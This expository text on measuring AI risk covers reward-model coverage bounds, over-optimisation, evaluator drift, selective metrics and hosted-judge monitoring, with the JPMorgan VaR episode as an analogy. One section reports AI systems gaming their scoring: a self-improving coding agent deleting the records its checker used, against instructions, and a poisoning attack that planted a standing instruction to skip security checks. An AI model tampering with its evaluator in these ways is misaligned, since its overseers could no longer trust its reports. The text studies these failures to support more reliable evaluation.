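By Jensen's inequality, the coefficient is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With this reward model, the bound is therefore vacuous for any policy whose KL divergence from the training distribution exceeds 4.6 nats.

However, a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coverage coefficient. If a policy matches the reference policy except that 1% of its responses have a log ratio of 10, its KL divergence is about 0.09 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 15. The coverage bound is then much too loose. The additive bound is tighter, because the total variation distance is only about 0.01, which limits the average error to 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. For a policy that writes only a ninth of the old responses, the coverage bound is tighter, with a limit of 0.3 compared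 with 0.99 from total variation. A tester who knows both quantities can use the smaller limit.

The derivation requires absolute continuity, meaning that the policy never produces a response that has zero probability under the training distribution. Otherwise $w$ does not exist for those responses, and the reward model's training error is no evidence of its accuracy on them. Language models usually give every string some probability, so the condition tends to hold, but the $\chi^2$ divergence can still be enormous or infinite. The training distribution must also cover the prompts. Tang and colleagues show that $C(\theta)$ is at most a coefficient for the prompts times a worst-case coefficient for the responses.

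A developer also cannot normally measure $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$, which compares the learned reward with the target reward, because the labels record only which of two responses somebody preferred. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 0.2 to both rewards leaves that chance unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether the reward model's scores for a prompt are all 0.2 too high. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is useful evidence about the ordering of responses, but it does not measure $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$. The main text of the paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how tight the bound is for real systems.

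### Low error with high regret

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a very bad policy when used for training. Suppose that, for every prompt, 99% of the reference policy's responses have a target reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a target reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. A policy that maximises the learned reward without a penalty produces only responses from that 1%, so its learned reward is 1 and its target reward is 0.

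Regret is the gap between the best policy's target reward and this policy's, which is 0.9 in this example. The coverage coefficient is 10 and the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is exactly 1.0, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is attained and can't be tightened without further assumptions. If the worthless responses made up 0.01% of the total, the reward model's error would fall to 0.01 but the regret would still be 0.9, so no fixed level of error guarantees low regret for every data distribution.

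For a given distribution, a low enough error does guarantee low regret, provided that the data cover the relevant policies. Let $\hat\theta$ maximise the learned reward and $\theta^\star$ the target reward. As in the earlier near-optimality argument, only the errors on these two policies matter:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\big[C(\hat\theta)+C(\theta^\star)\big]\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}.$$

If the prompts have the same distribution and every response to a prompt has a training probability of at least $p$, no policy's coefficient exceeds $1/\sqrt p$. Regret is then at most $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}/\sqrt p$. For example, if $p=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}=0.005$, regret is at most 0.1.

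That guarantee works when there are only a few dozen possible actions. A 100-word response in which each word has a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the same guarantee would need an error below $10^{-16}$. For language models, useful guarantees have to come from limiting how far the policy moves.

### Choosing a policy after seeing its scores

The reward-shift term holds for every policy, even one that training has steered towards the reward model's mistakes, because the coverage coefficient accounts for the steering. But the sampling term, like Hoeffding's bound for a single model, fails if the developer scores many checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and keeps the best.

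Tang and colleagues cover this case with a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The developer first chooses a probability distribution over policies, called the prior, without looking at the evaluation data. After seeing the scores, the developer can choose any other distribution, called the posterior, including one that puts all its weight on a single policy. The bound applies to the average policy under the posterior. It replaces $\ln(4/\delta)$ in the sampling term with

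$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior})+\ln(8/\delta).$$

This KL divergence compares two distributions over policies and is unrelated to the penalty on responses. It enters the bound to account for choosing a policy after seeing the data. For a hundred checkpoints with equal prior weight, picking one gives a divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$. In the example with 10,000 prompts, this raises the sampling term from 3.3 points to 5.0. A million checkpoints would raise it only to 6.9.

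The sampling term is much larger if the posterior can be anywhere in the space of a network's weights. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution around the starting weights and the posterior has the same width, but training has moved each of a billion weights by a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation. The KL divergence is then $10^9\times0.01^2/2=50{,}000$. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling term exceeds 3.5, which is more than the clipped score's total range of 1.5. Choosing from a list of checkpoints avoids this, as long as the developer trained them without the evaluation prompts.

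More prompts reduce the penalty for choosing the metric after training but do not change the reward-shift term, which now contains the average coverage coefficient under the posterior.

### How optimisation widens the gap

To find out which of the failures allowed by the bounds happen in practice, researchers need a target reward that they can measure. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while recording the gold score.

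The gold score first rose and then fell, an effect known as over-optimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the first curve, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, which is a better test than fitting the data used to choose it.

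Random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the learned reward is the target plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the learned reward still raises the target, only more slowly. When the noise variance is one quarter of the target's, the target rises by 80% of each gain in the learned reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data, which is the problem that the coverage coefficient measures. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping.

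Larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but these were the only two sizes compared.

The effect also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the preference data in one step, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are the target. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

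*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much preference data is needed to support a given amount of optimisation. The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached for any $n$. For the smallest reward model, this peak grew almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

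The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% for the same reward model, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when added noise reversed a third of the labels. The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve fitted better for the two larger reward models when the labels had no noise.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a ceiling that explains the slow growth. Suppose the target rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats can then improve on the reference policy by at most

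$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit comes from the number of labelled responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a new prompt, and the labels contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. If $p=0.01$ and $M=300{,}000$, the limit is $4.2\sigma$, and a KL budget above 8.7 nats does not raise it. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 12%.

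The theorem limits the gain but does not predict the fall after the peak. Its proof that a policy can come close to the ceiling uses an ideal reward model, equal to the average target reward given the comparisons. Optimising further against such a model would never lower the expected target reward. In the experiment, the researchers again used the gold model in place of people, and they selected among sampled responses without training a policy. They also used gold scores to find the best $n$, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

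### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to keep the policy near the reference policy. The policy that maximises the learned reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its learned reward. In the earlier example with 1% worthless responses, the reference policy has a target reward of 0.89. With $\beta=0.05$, about 7% of the new policy's responses are worthless and the target reward falls to 0.84. With $\beta=0.02$, 60% are worthless and the target reward falls to 0.36. A strong penalty limits the harm, but the learned reward rises in both cases, so the developer could not detect the harm by monitoring it.

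The penalty also prevents some real improvements. Keeping the coverage coefficient at 3 or below requires a KL divergence of at most 2.2 nats, and Aouad and colleagues' formula then caps the gain at $2.1\sigma$, half of what 300,000 comparisons might support. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it increased the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method may be wrong for the other.

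A developer can instead collect new preferences on the current policy's responses. If a share $c$ of the reward model's training distribution comes from the current policy on deployment prompts, $w$ is at most $1/c$ and the coverage coefficient is at most $1/\sqrt c$. With a share of one quarter, the coefficient is at most 2, however far the policy has moved from the original reference. But this limit applies only to the policy that generated those responses. If the developer keeps training that policy against the new reward model, the coefficient can grow again.

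Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score. If the curve's constants were $a=1$ and $b=0.5$ (invented values), a single round would peak at a gold score of 1.4, and four rounds over the same distance would reach 3.2. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it with repeated rounds. Each round also requires more labels and changes the evaluator, so the developer has to rescore old responses before comparing policies from different rounds.

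Another approach, in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025), is to train a policy so that it performs well and an evaluator can accurately predict its performance. The policy maximises $f-\lambda g$, where $f$ is its expected return (the total reward it collects), $g$ is the evaluator's mean squared prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

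If the evaluator stays fixed, predictability has a price. Let policy 1 be optimal for $\lambda_1$ and policy 2 for a larger $\lambda_2$. Then

$$f_1-\lambda_1g_1\ge f_2-\lambda_1g_2,\qquad f_2-\lambda_2g_2\ge f_1-\lambda_2g_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(g_2-g_1)\le0$, so policy 2's prediction error is no larger than policy 1's. The first inequality then gives $f_1-f_2\ge\lambda_1(g_1-g_2)\ge0$, so policy 2's return is no higher than policy 1's. In three simple video games, stronger penalties reduced both prediction error and return. The evaluator was fixed, but its errors can vary with the agent it judges, so the policy could lower the error only by moving towards behaviour that the evaluator already predicted well.

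Deshmukh and colleagues reduced this cost by training the evaluator alongside the policy. Their evaluator observes the policy's results in a few short test scenarios and predicts its return from other starting points. In three simulated control tasks, returns were between 99.9% and 105.2% of those from standard training. They compared the prediction errors with those of three established methods applied to conventionally trained policies:

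| Task | Trained evaluator | Best established method |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Reacher (arm control) | 13.9 | 35.3 |
| Ant (walking) | 16.5 | 15.8 |

The difference on Ant is well within the statistical error. In a navigation task whose test scenarios left out the obstacles, the new method still had the lowest error, at 1.65 compared with 2.11 for the best method on a conventionally trained policy. The returns were similar.

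These experiments cover games, simulated control and navigation, where the simulator provides the true reward after every action. Both the evaluator's training and the penalty on the policy use those rewards. An RLHF developer does not have them, so without fresh human judgements, the same method would train a policy whose learned reward is easy to predict, and the error relative to the target reward could be as large as before.

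## How can measured risk fall when nothing has improved?

Developers often change a model and its evaluator between one report and the next. Suppose the first report gives the risk of model $h$ under evaluator $e$, and the second gives the risk of a new model $h'$ under a new evaluator $e'$, on the same data distribution. Adding and subtracting the new model's risk under the old evaluator splits the reported change into two parts:

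$$R_{e'}(h')-R_e(h)=\big[R_e(h')-R_e(h)\big]+\big[R_{e'}(h')-R_e(h')\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the model, measured with the old evaluator, and the second is the change in the evaluator, measured on the new model. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much each contributed.

For example, suppose the old model fails 8% of cases. The new model would fail 10% under the old rule, but a new rule passes half of those failures, so the developer reports 5%. The reported change of −3 points is +2 from the model and −5 from the new rule. If the developer releases any model with a lower reported risk than the last one, it would release this model, although it is worse by the old rule. The model could be any amount worse and still be released, because a rule that passes everything gives every model a risk of zero.

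### When a reported fall proves improvement

A safer rule requires a fall too large for the new evaluator to explain. Suppose the two evaluators' losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the new model's outputs. The second bracket is then at least $-\varepsilon$. Writing $D$ for the reported fall, $R_e(h)-R_{e'}(h')$, we get

$$R_e(h)-R_e(h')=D+\big[R_{e'}(h')-R_e(h')\big]\;\ge\;D-\varepsilon.$$

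If the reported fall $D is larger than $\varepsilon$, the new model is therefore better under the old evaluator by at least $D-\varepsilon$. For example, if reported risk falls from 8% to 5% and $\varepsilon$ is 2 points, the improvement is at least 1 point. If $\varepsilon$ is 4 points, the same fall doesn't guarantee any improvement, since the new model's risk under the old evaluator could be as high as 9%.

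Without more information, a fall in measured risk of $\varepsilon$ or less does not show that the model improved, because an unchanged model scored more leniently the second time could have produced the same two figures.

Earlier, a lead between two models had to exceed $2\varepsilon$ to survive a change of evaluator, because the change affected both models' scores. Here only the new model's score comes from the new evaluator, so the fall only has to exceed $\varepsilon$. If the limit also holds for the old model's outputs, the same fall proves improvement under the new evaluator too. The old model's risk under the new evaluator is at least $R_e(h)-\varepsilon$, so it exceeds the new model's by at least $D-\varepsilon$.

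Measured risk can fall without a real improvement only if the new evaluator passes outputs that the old one failed. If the new evaluator fails everything that the old one failed, any reported fall is also real under the old evaluator. A software team that adds tests to its suite and removes none can therefore compare its new failure rate with the old one without knowing $\varepsilon$. When the new evaluator is stricter in some ways and more lenient in others, a bound on how often it passes outputs that the old one failed is enough to limit the false improvement.

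These calculations treat both risks as known, but a tester can only estimate them from samples. If each report uses a separate sample of 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.7 points for the difference at 95% confidence. With $\varepsilon$ at 2 points, the measured fall must exceed 3.7 points, so a fall from 8% to 5% would not be enough. The tester must also establish $\varepsilon$ on the new model's outputs, since training may have moved them towards answers that only the new evaluator accepts.

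### Eight revisions of one point each

Suppose a model fails 800 of 10,000 cases and never changes. Its developer revises the scoring rule eight times, and each revision passes another 100 of the failures. The first revision might accept alternative spellings, and the second might accept answers without units. Reported risk falls from 8% to 7% after the first revision and reaches zero after the eighth, when the rule passes everything the model produces.

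A company that counts any fall in measured risk as an improvement would record eight in a row. Applying the $\varepsilon$ test at each step would show none, because each 1-point fall only equals the 1-point difference between successive evaluators. But comparing the first report with the last while keeping $\varepsilon$ at 1 point would appear to prove a 7-point improvement. The correct $\varepsilon$ for that comparison is the difference between the first and last evaluators, which is 8 points here, so a limit on each revision needs a limit on total drift as well.

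The model could also have been getting worse. If its risk under the original rule rose by half a percentage point each round, and each revision counted another 1.5 points of failures as passes, the eight reports would be the same. By the end, the reported risk would be zero, but the risk under the original rule would be 12%.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a team uses an AI judge, and each new version of the judge is equally likely to raise or lower the model's measured risk by 1 percentage point. If the team adopted every version, these changes would cancel on average. But if it adopts only the versions that lower measured risk, it will adopt about eight of the next sixteen, and measured risk will again fall from 8% to about zero.

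### Redefinition, drift and gaming

Measured risk can fall without improvement for several reasons, and the remedies differ. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that contribute to their own development, distinguishes between changes in the criteria for judging updates, distortion from a fixed but biased evaluator, and direct interference with the measurement.

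Someone may change the rule deliberately, as in the eight revisions, or it may drift without a plan. Both effects appear in the second bracket of the split. A deliberate change usually leaves a record, but with drift there may be no decision to find. Human raters may grow more tolerant as they get used to a style of answer, or the supplier of an AI judge may update it without telling its customers. Scoring some old outputs again would reveal either kind of change.

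Exploiting a fixed metric is harder to detect. The evaluator stays the same, so the second bracket is zero and the whole fall in measured risk appears as improvement in the model. The $\varepsilon$ test correctly shows that the model has improved under the old evaluator, but it can't reveal that the model hasn't improved on what the evaluator was supposed to measure. Examples include GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code in METR's tests and the over-optimised reward models in the previous section.

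*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the evaluator missed security problems. Researchers planted benchmark tasks that led a self-improving coding system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

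Ordinary software tests can also miss many changes in behaviour. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues, the tests supplied with software projects rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed a coding agent's behaviour. Test suites designed by a search procedure to detect such changes rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left behaviour the same. So a score can stay level or improve while a fixed set of tests misses most of what has changed.

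### Choosing the most flattering of K metrics

A developer can also lower a reported risk by calculating many metrics and, after seeing the results, publishing only the lowest. Each metric may be reasonable, and none needs to change.

The statistical penalty follows from the bound for a single metric. For one metric chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true risk exceeds the measured risk by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With $K$ metrics, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most $Ke^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

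$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this margin holds for all $K$ metrics at once, and so for whichever one the developer publishes. The metrics can overlap or be closely related, because adding up the probabilities does not assume independence. For 1,000 cases at 95% confidence, the margin grows as follows:

| Metrics considered, $K$ | Margin |
|---|---|
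| 1 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 7.0 points |

To see why the correction matters, take a model whose true risk is 8% under each of 100 metrics, and suppose the sampling errors are independent. On 1,000 cases, the lowest of the 100 measured risks will typically be about 6%. The developer can therefore report a fall of 2 points without changing anything. An exact binomial calculation that treats the published metric as the only one gives an upper limit of 7.4%, which is below the true risk. Allowing for all 100 metrics raises the limit to about 8.9%. (Hoeffding's margin is looser at low error rates, and even the uncorrected version would happen to cover the truth in this example.)

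$K$ has to count every metric the developer might have published, including those that looked bad and were dropped. An outsider usually doesn't know that number. Listing the metrics before the test fixes $K$, but no value of $K$ covers a metric that someone invents while reading through the failures. The tester needs fresh cases to evaluate that metric.

The correction deals only with sampling error, so the developer can still publish whichever metric is genuinely the most lenient.

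### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Trading limits give banks a similar incentive to lower their measured risk. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase changed how it calculated the risk of a portfolio that already exceeded its risk limits, and the portfolio later lost billions of dollars.

The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a large collection of credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether borrowers seem likely to repay their debts. The bank measured the CIO's risk by value at risk (VaR), the daily loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in twenty. VaR is an amount of money, so the bounds for losses between 0 and 1 do not apply to it. We can still split a reported change in VaR, because the split is only arithmetic. The portfolio takes the place of the model, and the VaR formula takes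 the place of the evaluator.

According to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its own value-at-risk (VaR) limit in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million while the CIO waited for approval of a new VaR model. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the CIO's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not halved their positions, and almost all of the fall came from the change of model.

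The CIO was now comfortably within its limits and could take on more risk. According to the subcommittee, the face value of the portfolio's net positions grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

In January 2013, a JPMorgan Chase management task force reported serious faults in the new model and in its approval. The person who designed the model worked for the CIO and had not built a VaR model before. Staff ran it by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as the designer had intended, which probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the VaR. The bank's model reviewers approved the model after only limited testing against past results.

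Oversight inside the CIO was also weak. Its risk committee met infrequently, and some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. Its chief risk officer, appointed early in 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

The bank's results of 13 April 2012 gave investors only the new figure, a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the CIO, and did not mention the change of method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The same day it disclosed a trading loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to a 2013 order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The Senate subcommittee later put the total loss at $6.2 billion or more.

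JPMorgan disputed that it should have told investors sooner. In December 2012 Douglas Braunstein, then its chief financial officer, wrote to the SEC that the bank had reversed the "interim change" before filing its quarterly report in May, so no model change had occurred under the disclosure rules. *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure*, a press report posted by Better Markets, quotes the letter. On this reading, a bank could change its evaluator, publish a lower risk in its results announcement and change back before the formal filing without having to disclose the change.

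The size of the loss doesn't by itself prove that the VaR was wrong, because VaR gives a threshold for ordinary bad days without limiting the worst ones, and the losses built up over months. The evidence doesn't require a plan to deceive either, since the traders may have sincerely believed that the old model exaggerated their risk. But the spreadsheet error lowered the VaR when the CIO badly needed a lower figure. An error that doubled it would have kept the CIO over its limit, and somebody would probably have looked for the mistake.

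### AI systems that alter their own scoring

An AI system that improves itself may have access to the evaluator that determines which changes it keeps. One documented case from 2025 involves the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software, developed by researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere. The researchers asked it to fix a fault that made agents falsely claim to have run software tests. One version achieved a perfect score without fixing the fault. It removed the records that the researchers' checker used to detect false claims, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the history of changes.

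The checking rule did not change, so comparing its code before and after would have shown no change of evaluator. But in practice the evaluator includes the records the rule reads, and those had changed. Scoring the new version from an independent record of its actions would have shown that the second bracket was large and negative.

Evaluators can also change by design, without tampering. Pu and colleagues describe MASS, a 2026 system that trains a language model and then uses the updated model to perform tasks, improve its own workflow and evaluate the results. Its results over two cycles therefore combine changes in all three roles. The researchers also used outside judgements. Without them, a better score could have meant either better work or more lenient marking.

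The survey cites several other experiments from 2026 in which scores and quality separated:

- Model-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse.
- Graders became more permissive although the systems they graded had gained no ability.
- Systems that trained a question-writer and a question-answerer together increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

In the last of these, the two components share their errors, so agreement between them is poor evidence that an answer is right. Gong and colleagues point out a related danger when developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected. Any output the evaluator wrongly approved is then used to teach the revised version what to approve.

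These cases come from research systems, so they don't show how common the problem is in commercial products. They also don't require anything like an intention to cheat. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a change to the scoring that raises the score, if the system can make one, for the same reason that the team in the earlier example kept lenient versions of its judge.

### Telling correction from concealment

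Sometimes measured risk falls because the new evaluator corrects the old one's mistakes. Answer keys contain errors, and software tests can reject code that works, as published corrections to well-known benchmarks have shown. Suppose 300 of a model's 800 failures were correct answers that the key had marked wrong. If the key had no other mistakes, the model's measured risk should have been 5%. Keeping the old key would leave the false figure in place and might lead developers to train the model towards wrong answers.

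Correcting the answer key does not improve the model. The developer can say that the model is better than people thought, but to claim that it has improved, the developer has to score the old model with the corrected key as well. Pu and colleagues recommend rescoring earlier candidates in this way, and add that the revised criteria need their own validation.

Reporting all four combinations of model and evaluator makes most of these questions easier. The figures below extend the first example in this section:

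| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 7% |
| New model | 10% | 5% |

Reporting only the fall from 8% to 5% would hide the fact that the new model is 2 points worse than the old one under the old evaluator and 2 points better under the new evaluator. The change of evaluator lowered the old model's risk by 1 point and the new model's by 5. Either the old evaluator was penalising something good that only the new model does, or somebody fitted the new evaluator to the new model. The table cannot show which explanation is correct, so the next step is to examine the new model's outputs on which the two evaluators disagree.

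How the developer found the mistakes matters, because a review that covers only failures can lower the measured risk but never raise it, however honest the reviewers are. Suppose the developer also checks a random 1,000 of the 9,200 passes and finds that 20 should have failed. That suggests about 184 wrong passes in total, which makes the corrected risk $(800-300+184)/10{,}000$, or 6.8%, instead of 5%. The reviewers should not know which model wrote an answer or how a decision would affect its score.

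A real correction should also apply beyond the cases that prompted it. If the new rule identifies a general kind of valid answer, it will still lower the model's measured risk on fresh cases, and it will help any rival model that gives the same kind of answer. Exceptions for particular items will not help on fresh cases. One benchmark that Pu and colleagues describe rescores unchanged agents alongside updated ones, to separate real gains from variation in the evaluation. If both agents' scores improve by the same amount, the gain should not be credited to the update.

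None of this shows that the new evaluator measures the right thing. Checking that requires an outcome that neither evaluator controls, such as whether a patient fell ill or software failed in use. A bank can compare its VaR with its actual daily losses. If a 95% VaR is accurate, losses should exceed it on about 3 days out of 60. If the reported VaR is half what it should be and daily results are normally distributed, losses will exceed it on about 12. So a bank that believed its old model was too cautious could have run both models for a quarter while keeping its limits tied to the old one. It would then have had fairly strong evidence about which was right before anyone traded on the lower figure.

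## What does freezing the evaluator protect, and what does it miss?

A team that never changes its evaluator cannot lower its measured risk by redefining success, and it can compare this year's scores with last year's. To freeze an AI judge, the team has to fix everything that can affect a score:

- the weights of the judging model
- the prompt and the rubric
- the code that reads the verdict, handles unreadable replies and combines several judges
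- the pass mark and any other thresholds
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) and the number of replies per item

The code that combines judges' verdicts is easy to overlook, but the way it handles ties can change the measured difference between two agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) used four AI judges to assess conversations between customer-service agents and shoppers. The judges split two against two on 27% of all the conversations tested. On retail tasks, counting ties as rejections gave an error of 0.5 points in the difference between two agents, while counting them as acceptances exaggerated the difference by 8.3 points.

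Freezing the evaluator restores one assumption of Hoeffding's bound, that the same loss scores the sample and defines the risk, so the evaluator gap in the additive bound is zero. The evaluator can still be random, as long as its randomness is independent across cases and its probabilities don't change. The other assumptions still need separate support, because the data can shift and developers can tune their models to a frozen test.

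Many teams cannot freeze the weights because their judge is hosted by a provider. Jiapeng Li resubmitted 100 previously judged software patches to three hosted judges with the same prompt, and 86% to 91% of each judge's verdicts matched the originals. The mismatches could have come from random sampling or a change at the provider, and the experiment could not separate the two.

### Has a hosted judge changed?

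When a monitored product's scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) separates these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people scored before monitoring began. The original judge also scores the anchors, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human ones. During monitoring, the team mixes a randomly chosen anchor into the stream at regular intervals and has the current judge score it. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a shift in the average gap points to the judge.

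The team will want to check the results after every anchor, but an ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single check. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each further check. When Yitao Li simulated the common practice of repeating a z-test on the most recent results, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

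E-values avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. Let $g_i$ be the gap on the $i$-th anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $q_0$ be its original average. To test whether the judge has become harsher, start with one unit of imaginary money and multiply it after each anchor by

$$e_i=1+\lambda_i\,(q_0-g_i).$$

The team chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing $g_i$ and keeps it small enough that $e_i$ cannot be negative. If the judge has not changed, $g_i$ averages $q_0$ and $e_i$ averages 1, so the bets make no money on average. This makes $e_i$ an e-value, which is any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. If the judge has become harsher, $g_i$ tends to fall below $q_0$ and the money grows.

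If the judge is unchanged, the chance of the money ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality, proved in 1939). For example, suppose the bettor starts with one unit and stops on reaching 20. No stopping rule can raise the expected money in a fair game above the starting unit, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the money after every anchor and stop whenever it likes.

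Five scoring criteria and two directions of change give ten tests. They share a total false-alarm rate of 10%, so each raises an alarm when its money reaches 100 units. Suppose the original judge matched the human scores on average, and the new one lowers every score by 0.2, which lowers the rescaled gap by 0.1. If the scores had no other variation, a stake of 1 would multiply the money by 1.1 at each anchor. The money would reach 100 units after 49 anchors, or 245 items if one in every five is an anchor. Real scores vary, so detecting a change of that size usually takes longer.

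A confidence sequence applies the same principle to estimates. It gives an interval for each sample size, and all the intervals contain the true value together with a stated probability. One method bets against every possible value of the average and discards a value once the bets against it have made enough money. A cruder method uses Hoeffding's bound with an error allowance of $0.05/(n(n+1))$ at case $n$, which adds up to 0.05 over all $n$. After 10,000 cases the margin is 3.3 points instead of 1.2, but the bound also holds at every earlier and later case, so a tester can stop as soon as the result looks good.

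Yitao Li tested the anchor method on 1,498 rated responses from AI assistants (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and 1,498 rated summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. One change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, and another told the original model to mark more strictly. With 200 anchors and one in every five positions, the results for assistant responses over 60 streams were:

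| Test | False alarms | New model detected | Median delay | Strict prompt detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-values | 3% | 97% | 498 items | 97% | 370 items |
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 130 items | 73% | 138 items |
| Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector | 8% | 8% | 555 items | 65% | 530 items |

The z-test's speed is of little use because it raises so many false alarms. On summaries, the e-values detected the new model in 83% of streams after a median of 555 items, and the strict prompt in all streams after a median of 205. A smaller budget, with 50 anchors and one in every twenty positions, cut detection of the new model to only 7% of streams on both datasets.

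The method runs another set of bets on the product's own scores. If both alarms sound, it attributes the change to the judge unless the product alarm came first by more than a set number of items. With a limit of 300 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 120 streams of assistant responses in which the judge was given the strict prompt, and in none of 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams the product had also got worse. The study counts "judge" as the correct answer there, so a real decline can go unreported until the team has repaired the judge.

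If the product changes and the judge does not, the theorems limit the chance of blaming the judge to at most 10%. The paper's conclusion claims the same limit for blaming the product when the judge changed, but the theorems show only that this mistake depends on which alarm sounds first. With too few anchors and a limit of 50 items, the method blamed the product in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed.

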